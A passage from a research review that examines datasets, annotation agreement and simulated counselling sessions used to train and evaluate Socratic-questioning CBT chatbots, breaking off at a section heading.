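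In other chains, the questions lead the client to the target answer. In one, a client who is about to become a dentist says this means nothing because anyone could do it. The target thought is that becoming a dentist is very difficult and that the client is proud. GPT-4 asks whether it took years of hard study, adding "didn't it?", and then asks whether that wouldn't make the achievement significant. The client agrees each time and ends up feeling "a bit proud", which matches the target thought the chain had to reach.

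GPT-4 may have learned this from its examples. In one, taken from Padesky's 1993 address, a man calls himself a complete failure. The therapist asks whether a "complete failure" could have responded so successfully to his wife's request, and he says "I guess not." By Padesky's standard, this is closer to changing a mind than to guiding discovery, because the question has only one acceptable answer.

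The invented client also tends to recall helpful facts. An earlier version of *Socratic Reasoning Improves Positive Text Rewriting* includes a longer chain for the unemployed client who feels like a failure. When asked about times they felt otherwise, the client remembers always being good at projects and teamwork. A real client might say there were none. If GPT-4 wrote a chain for the client with the unanswered email, the client could recall that the manager is always slow to reply and never mention the two colleagues who lost their jobs. A chatbot trained on enough chains like this could learn that evidence questions always lead to reassuring answers.

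### How well the chains work

The researchers used the chains to fine-tune two small models, Llama 2 and Mistral. With *t* for the negative thought, *b* for the background, *s* for the chain and *r* for the positive thought, the training objective amounts to

P(s, r | t, b) = P(s | t, b) × P(r | t, b, s)

The model learns to write the chain and then a positive thought that follows from it. In use, it receives only the original thought and any background, and writes both sides of the conversation. Someone who typed in the worry about the email would get a finished reframe without answering any questions.

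Training with the chains improved the reframes. Models trained with them scored almost 2 points higher on average than models trained without them on BLEU, the main measure, which counts overlapping words and phrases on a scale up to 100. On the practitioners' set, Mistral rose from 30.0 to 31.7. Asking a model to reason Socratically without this training did not help. On the same set, ChatGPT scored 30.6 when asked to reason Socratically and 31.6 when asked to think step by step.

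Two computer science students also compared 100 reframes and preferred the version of Mistral trained with chains in more than 65% of cases, with about 30% tied. They judged the final thoughts, so the result is weak evidence about the questions.

Another measure, called REV, tests whether a chain adds information beyond the original thought:

REV = log P(r | t, b, s) − log P(r | t, b)

A positive value means that the chain makes the positive thought easier to predict. The averages for the three datasets ranged from 0.81 to 1.47. But GPT-4 had already seen the positive thought when it wrote the chain. In the essay example, the positive thought mentions asking for help, and one of GPT-4's questions suggests a teacher or a study group. Some of the added information probably leaked from the positive thought into the questions. The BLEU results don't have this problem, because the fine-tuned models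 wrote their own chains without seeing the positive thought.

The researchers also found that the chains became steadily more positive from start to finish, and took this as evidence of gradual reframing. But this trend would be expected anyway, because the positive ending was fixed in advance. In a real session the mood can drop halfway, for example when the client mentions the two colleagues.

Three computer science students rated 100 chains, and 14 mental health experts and clinical psychology students each rated three. Both groups found the chains helpful. They used three of the five items from the Socratic Questioning Scale, developed for therapy transcripts. The three items cover alternative perspectives, attention to the person's emotions and situation, and open-ended questions. The main doubt about the chains is whether a real client would have given the answers in them, and the raters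 did not have to judge this.

The synthetic counselling sessions in CACTUS also take their personas and negative thoughts from Pattern Reframe, according to *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026). A developer who trains a model on SocraticReframe and tests it on CACTUS could therefore be testing it on thoughts from its training data.

### PsyAdvisor and the choice of when to ask

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PsyAdvisor*, used the language model GLM-4 to explain questions already present in dialogues. They collected 3,865 Chinese conversations: 300 from the counselling platform Xinling, 3,134 based on counselling reports, and 431 from Psy-Insight. Their dataset, ProPsyC, consists of the 2,001 conversations that had more than ten turns and included some proactive questioning. GLM-4 labelled most of the turns, then added notes on why the counsellor chose each strategy and why the client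 reacted as they did.

PsyAdvisor is a small model trained on ProPsyC. It reads the conversation so far, recommends one of 12 strategies and gives a reason, and a separate chatbot writes the reply. Four of the strategies count as proactive. "Invite to adopt a new perspective" is the closest to an alternative question, and would cover "What else could explain the silence?" Only 218 turns (1.35%) have this label, while 30% ask for subjective information such as feelings.

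The same imbalance appears outside the data that Hu and colleagues selected. Li, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling*, created the labelling scheme that PsyAdvisor adapted. They applied it to 520 real sessions from Xinling and found that 353 of 29,399 counsellor labels (1.2%) were invitations to take a new perspective. Counsellors on the platform apparently ask such questions rarely, so general counselling data will contain few examples, however careful the labelling is.

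With PsyAdvisor, chatbots asked far more questions. The share of GPT-4o's strategies that were proactive rose from 21% to 59%, and the share that drew a positive reaction from the client rose from 55% to 82%, which Hu and colleagues take as evidence of good timing. Language models played the clients, and Hu and colleagues had to instruct them to be defensive because simulated clients are otherwise "extremely easy to persuade".

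Counting positive reactions could also classify a Socratic question as badly timed when it leads the client to rethink a fear. Suppose the client says, "I suppose I don't know I'll be fired, only that I haven't had an answer." Li and colleagues list this kind of reformulation as a positive reaction, but Hu and colleagues moved it to the negative reactions under the name "reconstruction", which they define as reframing an opinion or changing behaviour. Only 0.64% of client turns in ProPsyC have this label, so the effect on the average is small, but these are the turns that a Socratic question is meant to produce.

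The human evaluation of PsyAdvisor is weaker than that of the Socratic Inquiry Framework. The raters, three psychology graduate students and a senior counsellor, knew which chatbots had PsyAdvisor. GPT-4o's rating for strategy effectiveness rose from 1.31 to 1.90 out of 2 with PsyAdvisor, but the scoring criteria also changed. A 2 originally meant that the strategy succeeded, but for chatbots with PsyAdvisor it meant that the chatbot followed the advice and the client engaged positively.

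PsyAdvisor is much better at deciding whether to ask than what to ask. It agreed with experts 85% of the time on whether to be proactive, but only 37% of the time on the exact strategy. Always recommending a question about subjective information might have scored about 30%, if the test conversations resembled ProPsyC. Similarly, the strategy selector in the Socratic Inquiry Framework was right 72.1% of the time, but always choosing "question" would have scored nearly as well, since that strategy makes up 64.8% of the labels in its training data.

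Later researchers have criticised PsyAdvisor for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues object that its explanations justify strategies that someone had already chosen, and so don't teach a model how to choose. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *PsyProbe*, argue that PsyAdvisor doesn't model the client's psychological state in enough detail. Their system keeps a structured profile of the client, including possible errors in reasoning, and tracks missing information. For the client with the unanswered email, this could include how long the manager usually takes to reply. The system then drafts, criticises and revises a question.

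## How far annotators agree

A label is only useful for training if different people would assign the same one. If one annotator labels "How long does your manager usually take to answer you?" as an evidence question and another labels it as a request for facts, a chatbot trained on their work gets contradictory examples. Researchers check for this by having several annotators label the same items and calculating an agreement coefficient, which measures how far they agree beyond chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

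### Kappa and rare labels

Suppose two annotators read 100 therapist questions and mark those that test a belief. They disagree on 6, so they agree on 94%. That sounds excellent, but two people who marked questions at random would also agree on some of them. Kappa, the most common agreement coefficient, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each annotator marks half of the questions, chance alone would have them both mark a question 25% of the time and both skip it another 25%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50:

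κ = (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88

Now suppose each annotator marks only 6 questions, with 3 in common. They still disagree on 6, but two people who skip nearly everything will agree most of the time, whatever they read:

chance agreement = 0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.887

κ = (0.94 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.47

Equally careful annotators can have different kappa scores depending on how common a label is. If each annotator judges 97% of questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, kappa will be about 0.88 when half the questions test a belief and about 0.47 when only 3% do.

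The lower figure is still a useful warning. The second annotator confirms 47 of the 50 questions that the first marked when the label is common, but only 3 of 6 when it is rare. If a developer collected the rare questions to train a chatbot, another annotator would reject half of them.

### Alpha for turns with several labels

Kappa in this form assumes one label per item. Baldo and colleagues let their psychologists give a therapist's turn several of the ten moves, so they used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares disagreements:

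α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

They used Jaccard distance to measure how much two sets of labels differ. It is 1 minus the fraction of all distinct labels in the two sets that appear in both.

Suppose annotator A labels "You've had no answer, and it's frightening. When did you send the email?" as shared understanding and inquiry, while B labels it only as inquiry. They share one label out of two, so the distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Both label "What supports the idea that you'll be fired, and what goes against it?" as challenge, so the distance is 0. The observed disagreement is the average of the two distances, 0.25.

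For the expected disagreement, alpha ignores which turn each set came from and compares all four sets with one another. Of the six possible pairs, four have a distance of 1, one has 0.5 and one has 0, which gives an average of 0.75:

α = 1 − 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67

If only identical sets counted as agreement, alpha would drop to 0.40, although both annotators saw that the therapist was asking for information.

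### Crowdworkers and psychologists

Ang and colleagues report that crowdworkers reached a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.725 on SocratiQ. The five psychologists in Baldo and colleagues' study averaged an alpha of 0.627 on the human transcripts. Every pair scored between 0.593 and 0.658, so no single annotator pulled the average down much. A common rule of thumb is that an alpha of 0.8 is reliable and 0.667 is the minimum for tentative conclusions, so the psychologists' average is just below the minimum.

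This doesn't mean that crowdworkers are better annotators than psychologists, because the coefficients and the tasks differ. It is also unclear whether 0.725 covers all 3,600 questions or only the 3,169 with a majority label. If it covers only those, the figure for the whole sample would be nearer 0.61, assuming the five Socratic types are about equally common.

The separate results for each move say more about Socratic questions. They cover the human and synthetic transcripts together, 2,620 turns in all:

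| Move | Agreement among psychologists | Language model's agreement with them | Turns with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 0.710 | 0.761 | 1,472 |
| Shared understanding | 0.652 | 0.674 | 1,286 |
| Skill building | 0.592 | 0.670 | 79 |
| Action planning | 0.590 | 0.657 | 142 |
| Psychoeducation | 0.584 | 0.540 | 34 |
| Goal setting | 0.578 | 0.647 | 60 |
| Interpret | 0.454 | 0.539 | 176 |
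| Challenge | 0.335 | 0.467 | 66 |
| Process alignment | 0.329 | 0.306 | 9 |
| Support change | 0.185 | 0.326 | 47 |

Challenge, the label that covers belief-testing questions, has an alpha less than half that of inquiry, partly because it is rarer. Inquiry applies to about 56% of turns and challenge to 2.5%. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that, despite the lower alpha, two psychologists would disagree less often about challenge (3% of turns) than about inquiry (14%).

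Rarity can't explain the whole gap between inquiry and challenge, though, because goal setting and psychoeducation are even rarer and both score about 0.58. If rarity alone lowers the score for goal setting, a fairly clear label, then it accounts for about a third of the gap. This estimate is rough because it rests on so few turns.

Much of the remaining disagreement probably arises because annotators have to judge an utterance's function. A therapist who is teaching a skill, setting a goal or explaining how anxiety works usually does so in words that an annotator can point to. For challenge, interpretation and support for change, the annotator has to decide what the therapist is trying to achieve, and agreement on all three is low. "What makes you think so?" could be inquiry or challenge, and Baldo and colleagues list the two as a commonly confused pair.

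The SocratiQ workers rarely had this problem. Ang and colleagues had balanced the sample using word patterns, so none of the five Socratic types was rare and many questions had typical wording. Even someone who knows nothing about the delay can easily recognise "What else should we consider about the delay?" as a question about alternative viewpoints.

Oversampling rare cases is a sensible way to test a definition. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from language models, oversampled responses across the range of scores for one of the less common labels so that two experts would see both high and low cases. The paper notes that this sample was not intended to show how common the label is in the full collection. Agreement on such a sample doesn't carry over to the full collection either, since the same annotators could reach agreement of 0.88 on the sample and 0.47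 on ordinary transcripts. Ideally, a dataset's builders would report both figures.

Annotators can agree on function as well as they do on question type. In *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems* (2025), four annotators labelled counselling dialogues sentence by sentence, using 11 question categories and 11 categories from a standard code for counsellor behaviour. Fleiss' kappa was 0.60 for both, although the annotators checked their agreement on only three samples.

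Agreement also depends on who wrote the turns. On the synthetic transcripts, the psychologists' agreement averaged 0.599 when the model playing the therapist had to choose a move before each reply, and 0.522 when it didn't. Choosing a move first may give a turn a clearer purpose. The lower figure is a concern for anyone labelling synthetic dialogues, since most models write without this step.

### The categories that annotators confuse

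Agreement is higher in problem-solving therapy, where a therapist takes clients through set steps, from defining a problem to trying out a solution. Aghakhani, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Conversation to Automation*, had a domain expert and a researcher label 500 therapist utterances. Kappa ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across classes. It was higher for "generating alternative solutions" than for "therapeutic engagement", although only 36 utterances had the first label and 130 had the second.

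Here the rarer label was easier to annotate, probably because therapists tend to announce the step with phrases such as "brainstorming ideas", whereas almost any warm or attentive remark might count as engagement. The result doesn't apply directly to alternative questions in CBT, because "What else could you do about the leave?" asks for a solution and "What else could explain the silence?" asks for an explanation.

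In online counselling, Li and colleagues report an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 for labels on counsellors' utterances and 0.59 for labels on clients' utterances. They chose their 12 annotators from more than 100 applicants, partly through three exams. The best of the 12 averaged only 72% correct in the exams, before any further training.

These annotators had trouble separating interpretation from a category listed in the paper as "Invite to Take New Actions". That name mixes up two of the paper's labels, one for inviting the client to take new perspectives and one for inviting new actions. If the name refers to perspectives, the confusion is close to the one between leading and open questions. "Your manager is probably just busy" is an interpretation, "What else could explain the silence?" is an invitation, and "Could your manager just be busy?" falls between them.

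When labeling client statements, annotators confused "extending", where the client explores a topic more deeply, with "reformulation", where the client proposes a new view of it. For example, "I suppose I only know that I haven't had an answer" could be either. Socratic questions are supposed to lead to statements like this, which are among the hardest to label.

Training helps annotators agree. The three people who developed the scheme for Li and colleagues raised their kappa from 0.63 to 0.72 over five rounds of labelling and discussion. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators labelled the psychological defences in text written by people seeking support. Their kappa started at 0.50, fell to 0.43 after a change of protocol, and reached 0.67 in the fourth round. It was 0.64 in the final annotation, but by then both annotators could see a program's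 suggestions, which may have drawn them towards the same answers.

Higher agreement after training means the annotators have learned the same convention, which may still be a bad one. For example, two annotators who had learned to count leading questions as Socratic could reach a kappa of 0.9.

### Language models as annotators

The automatic labeller that Baldo and colleagues built agreed with the psychologists slightly more than the psychologists agreed with one another, averaging 0.644 against 0.627. Its agreement was higher on eight of the ten moves, including challenge.

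This result suggests that the model is about as good as one more psychologist and well short of an ideal annotator. If annotators make independent mistakes, someone who always gave the right answer would agree with each of them more than they agree with one another. For simple yes-or-no labels, that person's agreement score would be about the square root of theirs, which here would be √0.627 ≈ 0.79. The formula applies only loosely to sets of labels.

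Each of the model's labels comes from five runs of the same model, so the runs are not independent opinions. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure, the share of each move hardly changed, but a model can be consistently wrong. Of the four language models that Aghakhani and colleagues tested as annotators, Yi-1.5 gave the same labels on every run and was the least accurate. The most accurate, GPT-4o, had a weighted F1 of 0.76 when it was given only the utterance and 0.66 when it was also given the two previous ones. The extra context had some use, but the models sometimes labelled it instead of the therapist's latest words. Current models would probably make that mistake less often than these older ones.

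Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, used language models to rate recorded CBT sessions with people who had psychotic disorders or depression with psychosis. The researchers reduced the ratings on each session's 60 items to yes or no. Two supervisors reached a kappa of 0.71 on the ten sessions they both rated. Two of the three models tested reached 0.46 and 0.50 with their best settings.

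Six of the items concern guided discovery and are in effect functional labels for questions, such as using questions to examine the client's assumptions and to consider alternative explanations. On these six, the researchers' preferred setup had a balanced accuracy of 0.55, where guessing would give 0.5. It reached 0.87 on social skills training, where the items cover things like role play.

The poor result on guided discovery may partly reflect how the ratings work. A "yes" can mean that the therapist asked such a question or was right not to ask one, so the model also has to judge whether the session needed one. The supervisors' agreement of 0.71 covers all 60 items, and they may have agreed less on the six on guided discovery. The models were small by current standards, so a leading model might do better.

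In a separate trial, Pillai and colleagues compared the model's scores for CBT sessions with its scores for supportive sessions without CBT. Four CBT skills scored significantly higher in the CBT sessions, but guided discovery did not. However, the same therapist delivered both kinds of session and may have asked exploratory questions in both.

Two models can agree with each other without being right. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a study of motivational interviewing, three trained coders rated how well single counsellor replies kept to the goal of the conversation. Their average weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than larger disagreements, was only 0.13. Two automatic judges reached 0.728 with each other, but agreement between the automatic judge and the coders' consensus was only 0.38.

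Pillai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked clinicians and models to compare two versions of written feedback for therapists. The clinicians' average kappa was 0.15 for which version was more actionable and −0.02 for which was clearer, while two models reached 0.48 and 0.45. Similar training data may have given the models similar preferences. The clinicians may also have seen little difference between the versions, since clinicians rated both highly when scoring them separately.

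Teams can't yet rely on a model to predict which labels annotators will disagree on, so a small trial with human annotators is still the better test. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how language models behave when a user pushes them, had three models read its coding manual and rank the 17 codes by how well two readers would agree on each. The models' ranking correlated at only 0.29 with the average for the human coders, although the coders' own patterns of agreement also varied a lot.

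For common labels such as inquiry, it seems reasonable to let a model label a large collection and have people check a sample. For belief-testing questions, experts should review every turn the model labels as challenge, and a random sample of the other turns to find questions it missed.

### Majority votes and lasting disagreements

Most of these projects reduce several opinions to one label by majority vote. When there was no majority, Ang and colleagues dropped the question, while Li and colleagues sent the item to more annotators until one answer had a majority. Voting removes careless mistakes with little effort, and a single label makes it easier to train a classifier.

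However, voting tends to remove rare labels. Suppose 30 of 1,000 turns test a belief, and each of five annotators recognises 55% of them and wrongly marks 1% of the rest. Their agreement would be about 0.33, close to the psychologists' figure for challenge. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote keeps about 18 of the 30 turns and adds almost no false ones. Accepting every label that at least one annotator chose keeps about 29, but adds about 48 turns that don't test a belief.

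The rule for which labels count can also change a chatbot's score. Baldo and colleagues report a 63% match rate for models with move tools, counting only labels that a majority of the psychologists chose. The rate rose to 73% for the same replies when a label from any one psychologist was enough.

A team can have one person rule on disputed items instead of voting. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, this raised agreement among the human coders from 0.46 to 0.79, but the author explains that the higher figure largely measures how consistent that person's rulings were. The earlier figure better indicates how well a new annotator would apply the same manual.

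Both methods can hide differences in the standards annotators use. In *Rolling With Resistance*, kappa for sorting replies into four groups was 0.11 among all three coders but 0.52 between the two who were closest to an established code for motivational interviewing. The third coder apparently used a different standard. If three annotators think cognitive therapy is about correcting beliefs and two follow Padesky, the majority could label "Isn't your manager probably just busy?" as Socratic. The dataset would then not record the objection that many clinicians would consider most important.

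Disagreements are worth resolving if they come from a mistake or an unclear rule, but should be kept if both readings are reasonable. Sorting thousands of items this way is impractical, so the safest course is to publish the majority label along with every annotator's label and a note on each annotator's training. Developers could then train models on the proportion of annotators who chose each label. If three of five psychologists label "What makes you think so?" as challenge, the training target for that label would be 0.6 instead of 1.

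## The missing conversation: single questions and multi-turn dialogues

Suppose the client with the unanswered email says, "I am going to be fired," and the therapist asks, "What supports that idea, and what goes against it?" This is a clear evidence question. Whether it is a good question at that moment depends on what the two of them have already said:

| Earlier in the session | The question is | A good next step |
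|---|---|---|
| The client has described the email, the wait and the fear, but nobody has looked at the reasons for the fear | Apt | Ask it |
| The client has just sat down, hasn't slept for two nights and hasn't mentioned an email | Premature | Ask what happened |
| The client has already named the two colleagues and the stock count in answer to almost the same question | Repetitive | Summarise both sides, or ask about coping |

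If the therapist asks the question too early, the client has to weigh evidence about events the therapist hasn't heard about, and may feel that the therapist isn't taking the fear seriously. If the therapist repeats the question after the client has answered it, the client may decide that the therapist wasn't listening or wanted a different answer.

A single-turn record would contain only the client's last sentence, the question and its type label. All of these would be identical in all three cases, so a chatbot could not learn from the record when to ask the question.

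### What SocratiQ teaches about timing

SocratiQ pairs each question with more text than that, but the text is a passage from a written opinion, without the rest of the discussion.

The classifier that Ang and colleagues trained could identify a question's type from little more than its wording. Given only the passage, it scored 0.185, barely above the score of about 0.17 expected from guessing at random among the five Socratic types. Ang and colleagues also estimated how much each word influenced the classifier's decision, and the average was 0.118 for words in the question and 0.033 for words in the passage.

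The models that write questions had the same difficulty. When they received only the passage, they matched the type of question the forum user asked in just 37 to 40% of cases. A program that always asked for clarification would have matched it in about 33%.

Some mismatches are unavoidable. For example, the passage about voting rights comes with two questions from forum users, one about risks and the other about reasons, and a model cannot determine from the passage which one to choose. Several questions would also suit "I am going to be fired". In a therapy session, the earlier turns rule some of them out, but SocratiQ doesn't contain those turns.

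A chatbot can therefore learn from SocratiQ how people word an evidence question or an assumptions question, but very little about when to ask one. Ang and colleagues hope to add forum users' replies to each other and signs that someone changed their mind. That would show which questions follow which answers, but the data would still come from people who came to debate.

### Four ways to generate a session

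Recorded therapy is hard to share, so several teams have used language models to write longer dialogues. *HealMe* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) has the shortest, with three exchanges each. It used 1,000 negative thoughts from Pattern Reframe for training and 300 cases from another collection for testing, with ChatGPT playing both client and therapist.

The therapist first separates the event from the thought, then asks for other ways to see the event, and finally responds with sympathy and a suggestion. In the second step, the therapist might ask, "How would you comfort a friend in this situation?" The order is the same for every client in both training and testing, so the model learns a sensible sequence but never has to determine whether the client is ready for the next step.

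In *CACTUS*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) planned each session around the client. They used GPT-3.5 to fill in an intake form with details such as the client's age and reason for seeking help, and gave each client a positive, neutral or negative attitude. GPT-3.5 also received the client's negative thought and a finished reframe of it, picked three of twelve CBT techniques to get from the thought to the reframe, and wrote a plan. GPT-4o then wrote the whole session, including the client's side.

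A plan like this doesn't change with the client's answers. For the client with the unanswered email, it might list questions about evidence, then alternatives, then coping. If the client says, "I did miss two deadlines," a therapist would probably put the alternatives aside and ask about the deadlines, but the plan has no step for that. Lee, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real counsellors change strategy in response to what clients say, while their own system keeps its initial strategy.

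For DiaCBT, Zhou and colleagues also used one model, GPT-4o-mini, to write both speakers' lines. They based each client on a cognitive conceptualisation diagram, which therapists use to link a situation with the client's thoughts, feelings, behaviour and deeper beliefs. For the client with the unanswered email, the diagram might trace the fear of dismissal to a belief such as "I'm not good enough". They also gave the model a session framework and example segments from annotated transcripts. DiaCBT has five sessions for each of its 108 clients, so the therapist can return to a thought from an earlier week.

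When one model writes both speakers, the therapist's questions can be unrealistically well aimed. The model can place "How long does your manager usually take to answer you?" at the right moment because it also writes the answer, while a real therapist asks without knowing whether the answer will be two days or ten minutes. Lee, Kim and colleagues tried using separate models for the two roles, but crowdworkers found the single-model scripts more natural. This may be because a single writer can fit each line to the next, but it doesn't show that a therapist could have known what to ask.

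*CCD-CBT* separates what the two speakers know. It uses GPT-4o in three roles:

- The client agent has the full diagram and an attitude.
- The therapist agent never sees the client's diagram.
- The control agent builds its own version of the diagram from what the client has said, and gives the therapist agent an instruction for every turn.

The control agent can react to answers to some extent. In one published example, a client has a cold but is afraid to take time off work, and the agent skips two of the eight steps for exploring the problem, presumably because the client has already supplied that information. The agent's reconstructed diagrams scored 2.77 out of 3 for overall accuracy in an automatic comparison, but automatic thoughts scored lowest of any part, at 2.48. A therapist who gets the thought even slightly wrong will ask evidence questions about the wrong thing.

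The research team also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the diagram, the chatbot's score for guided discovery fell from 4.74 to 4.63 out of 6. The team did not test a version in which the therapist could see everything, so the benefit of separating the speakers is plausible but unproven.

The four collections compare as follows. An exchange is one turn by each speaker.

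| Collection | Size | Average length | When the plan is made | Closest thing to a question label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealMe | 1,300 dialogues | 3 exchanges | Same order for everyone | Step in the sequence |
| CACTUS | 31,577 dialogues | 16.6 exchanges | Before the session | Techniques for the whole dialogue |
| DiaCBT | 540 sessions | About 26 exchanges | Before the session | Strategy for each segment |
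| CCDChat, from *CCD-CBT* | 4,500 dialogues | 16.2 exchanges | During the session | Instruction for each therapist turn |

None of them labels individual questions by Socratic type. In DiaCBT, a single "working with automatic thoughts" label covers between 12 and 25 turns on average, depending on which published total is right.

The instructions in *CCD-CBT* are much closer to question labels, but the therapist agent doesn't always carry them out. In the example of the client with a cold, the instruction is to ask for evidence for and against the client's thought. The therapist agent instead tells the client that rest is part of working well, and asks whether they might be more efficient after a good rest. A developer who used the instructions as labels would add this leading question to the training data labeled as a balanced evidence question.

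### Filters and scores

For CACTUS, Lee, Kim and colleagues discarded dialogues with the wrong format or length, then had GPT-3.5 score the rest on six items from the Cognitive Therapy Scale. They removed any that averaged below 5 out of 6, which left 86.3% of the original dialogues. An average of 5 would be very good for a human therapist, so GPT-3.5's scores were probably too high. *CCD-CBT* later used GPT-4o-mini to score 150 of the CACTUS dialogues on the same six items. Their average was 4.66, although each had averaged at least 5 when GPT-3.5 scored it.

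*CCD-CBT* used a lower cut-off of 4 and kept 98% of its dialogues. For Zhou and colleagues' DiaCBT, trained annotators screened the segments and experts checked samples of their work. The annotators kept 2,613 of 3,600 segments (72.6%) and rewrote some of the therapist's questions because the model had made them too simple. The human and model filters used different criteria, but the result suggests that people catch faults that a model would miss.

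Xiao and colleagues could compare GPT-4 with human raters more directly. GPT-4 gave their training dialogues a perfect average of 3 for both empathy and logical coherence. Human experts, who rated a sample of 70, gave averages of 2.26 and 2.61.

Automatic scores are also hard to compare between papers. CAMEL, the chatbot trained on CACTUS, scored 4.40 for guided discovery in its developers' tests, 4.02 in tests by Zhou and colleagues, and 4.50 in *CCD-CBT*. In each case, the team's own chatbot scored highest on this measure. When *CCD-CBT* replaced GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, its chatbot's lead over CAMEL shrank from 0.24 to 0.07.

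Even with more consistent judges, the scores would not reflect whether questions were well timed. The Cognitive Therapy Scale has an item on pacing and efficient use of time, but Lee, Kim and colleagues left it out as unsuitable for text, and *CCD-CBT* uses the same six items they kept. A chatbot can therefore score well while asking good questions too early. Three psychologists who read CAMEL's conversations preferred it to a chatbot trained on Psych8k, but found that it tended to ask superficial questions and did not explore enough of what was specific to each client.

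### Clients who give in too easily

A badly timed question does little harm in a simulation if the client answers it anyway. Lee, Kim and colleagues noticed early on that clients played by language models were too positive, giving replies such as "I am willing to try it." Some clients named their own reasoning errors.

In HealMe, Xiao and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the client's replies until they met three criteria, one of which was following the therapist's instructions. A reply could pass if the client tried to think of alternatives and couldn't, but not if the client changed the subject. For 20 of the training cases, the researchers told ChatGPT to challenge the therapist and give only negative answers. Those clients would resist any question, so a model can't learn from them that a particular question came too soon.

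The client attitudes in CACTUS and *CCD-CBT* have a similar weakness. The researchers choose the attitude before the session, so a negative client may object to a well-timed question as readily as to a premature one. The attitude may also make little difference, although one would expect a defensive client to make guided discovery much harder. In *CCD-CBT*, dialogues with negative and positive clients both averaged 4.85 for guided discovery, and those with neutral clients averaged 4.97.

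Two papers try to make simulated clients less cooperative. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) describes "counselor-following", in which very cooperative clients inflate a chatbot's scores by responding well to superficial empathy. In its experiments, general-purpose models scored well by avoiding resistance. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) describes existing simulated clients as unusually open, receptive and emotionally stable. It introduces a client model that learns from examples of resistance and infers the client's motives before replying.

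*Beyond Compliance* defines resistance as avoiding or saying less about what the counsellor wants to discuss, because talking about it is uncomfortable. The client with the unanswered email might answer a question about the two colleagues by complaining about the commute. Such responses would help a chatbot learn when to ask a question, provided that the client becomes more evasive after a premature question and less evasive after a sympathetic one.

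Quiet resistance is harder to simulate. *When Clients Stop Following* acknowledges that its simulated clients may not cover passive withdrawal, and that its measure of resistance can miss a client who changes the subject while appearing to cooperate. Only later turns could show whether a client who says "Yeah, maybe" to every question is thinking hard or has given up, and sometimes even those turns would not be enough.

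### How models behave over a session

Baldo and colleagues compared three models from 2026 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra) with human clinicians. In one experiment, each model read a human therapy transcript up to a certain point and wrote the therapist's next turn. In the other, the models led entire sessions with simulated clients. The researchers ran both experiments with and without the ten therapeutic moves available as tools, and used their automatic labeller to count the moves.

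The table shows the percentage of therapist turns with each label, averaged across the three models:

| Move | Clinicians | Models continuing human sessions | The same, with tools | Models leading sessions | The same, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 27.4 | 64.4 | 44.1 | 46.0 | 43.2 |
| Shared understanding | 56.6 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 49.4 |
| Challenge | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 |
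| Skill building | 8.3 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Action planning | 4.3 | 4.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 7.1 |

When continuing human sessions, the models used inquiry more than twice as often as the clinicians, and reflected or summarised about a third as often. They used challenge, the label for testing a belief, about as often as the clinicians. The psychologists often disagreed about that label, so the figure is uncertain, but it suggests that the extra questions mostly sought information rather than tested beliefs.

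In one example, a client says their marriage has ended and they feel very down and anxious. The human therapist suggests focusing on the depression and asks whether that sounds all right. Of 16 turns the models wrote, 14 received only the inquiry label, including "How long ago did the divorce happen?" Any of these questions might be fine on its own, but a whole session of them would leave little room for summaries.

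Some of the gap comes from how Baldo and colleagues set up the comparison. Besides limiting the models to two sentences per turn, they told the models to do only one thing per turn, such as asking a question or reflecting, whereas a clinician could do both and get both labels. They also told the models to explore specifics and described a single question with no preamble as a valid turn.

Spoken language also raises the clinicians' figure for shared understanding, because the automatic labeller counts a lone "okay" towards it and therapists say "okay" much more often in speech than a chatbot needs to in text. The models' preference for questions is probably real, but a fairer comparison might show a smaller gap.

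When the models led their own sessions, inquiry dropped from 64.4% to 46.0% of turns, and shared understanding more than doubled. GPT 5.6 Terra changed the most, nearly halving its use of inquiry. Skill building almost disappeared. Baldo and colleagues attribute this to the influence of earlier turns, since a model will continue an exercise that a human therapist has started but rarely starts one itself.

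That explanation doesn't work as well for inquiry. The clinicians in the transcripts mostly reflected, so imitating them should have made the models ask fewer questions, not more. The two experiments also had different clients, which may account for part of the change.

The tools brought the models closer to the clinicians, mainly in the human sessions, where inquiry fell by about 20 percentage points, compared with less than 3 when the models led. Across all the moves in the human sessions, the tools reduced the average gap between models and clinicians from 7.8 to 4.2 percentage points, while putting the same descriptions in the prompt reduced it only to 7.3. The tools' effect varied a lot between models. GPT 5.6 Terra's gap fell from 9.3 to 2.2 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 9.5 to 7.5.

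Having to choose a move before writing may make a model consider alternatives to asking another question. But these figures measure how often the models used each move, not when. A model could match the clinicians' 27.4% by asking questions at random points, and some of those questions would still be premature or repetitive.

A long run of questions can also be appropriate. In one human session, the therapist suggests that the client call a friend when a negative assumption comes up, then asks what would happen if the friend didn't answer. The client says they would feel deeply hurt, and the therapist asks what idea lies behind the hurt. The next 55 or so turns are mainly inquiry, and then the therapist returns to planning. By then, the client has disclosed thoughts of suicide, which the therapist might have missed by moving straight to a plan.

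### When the questioning should end

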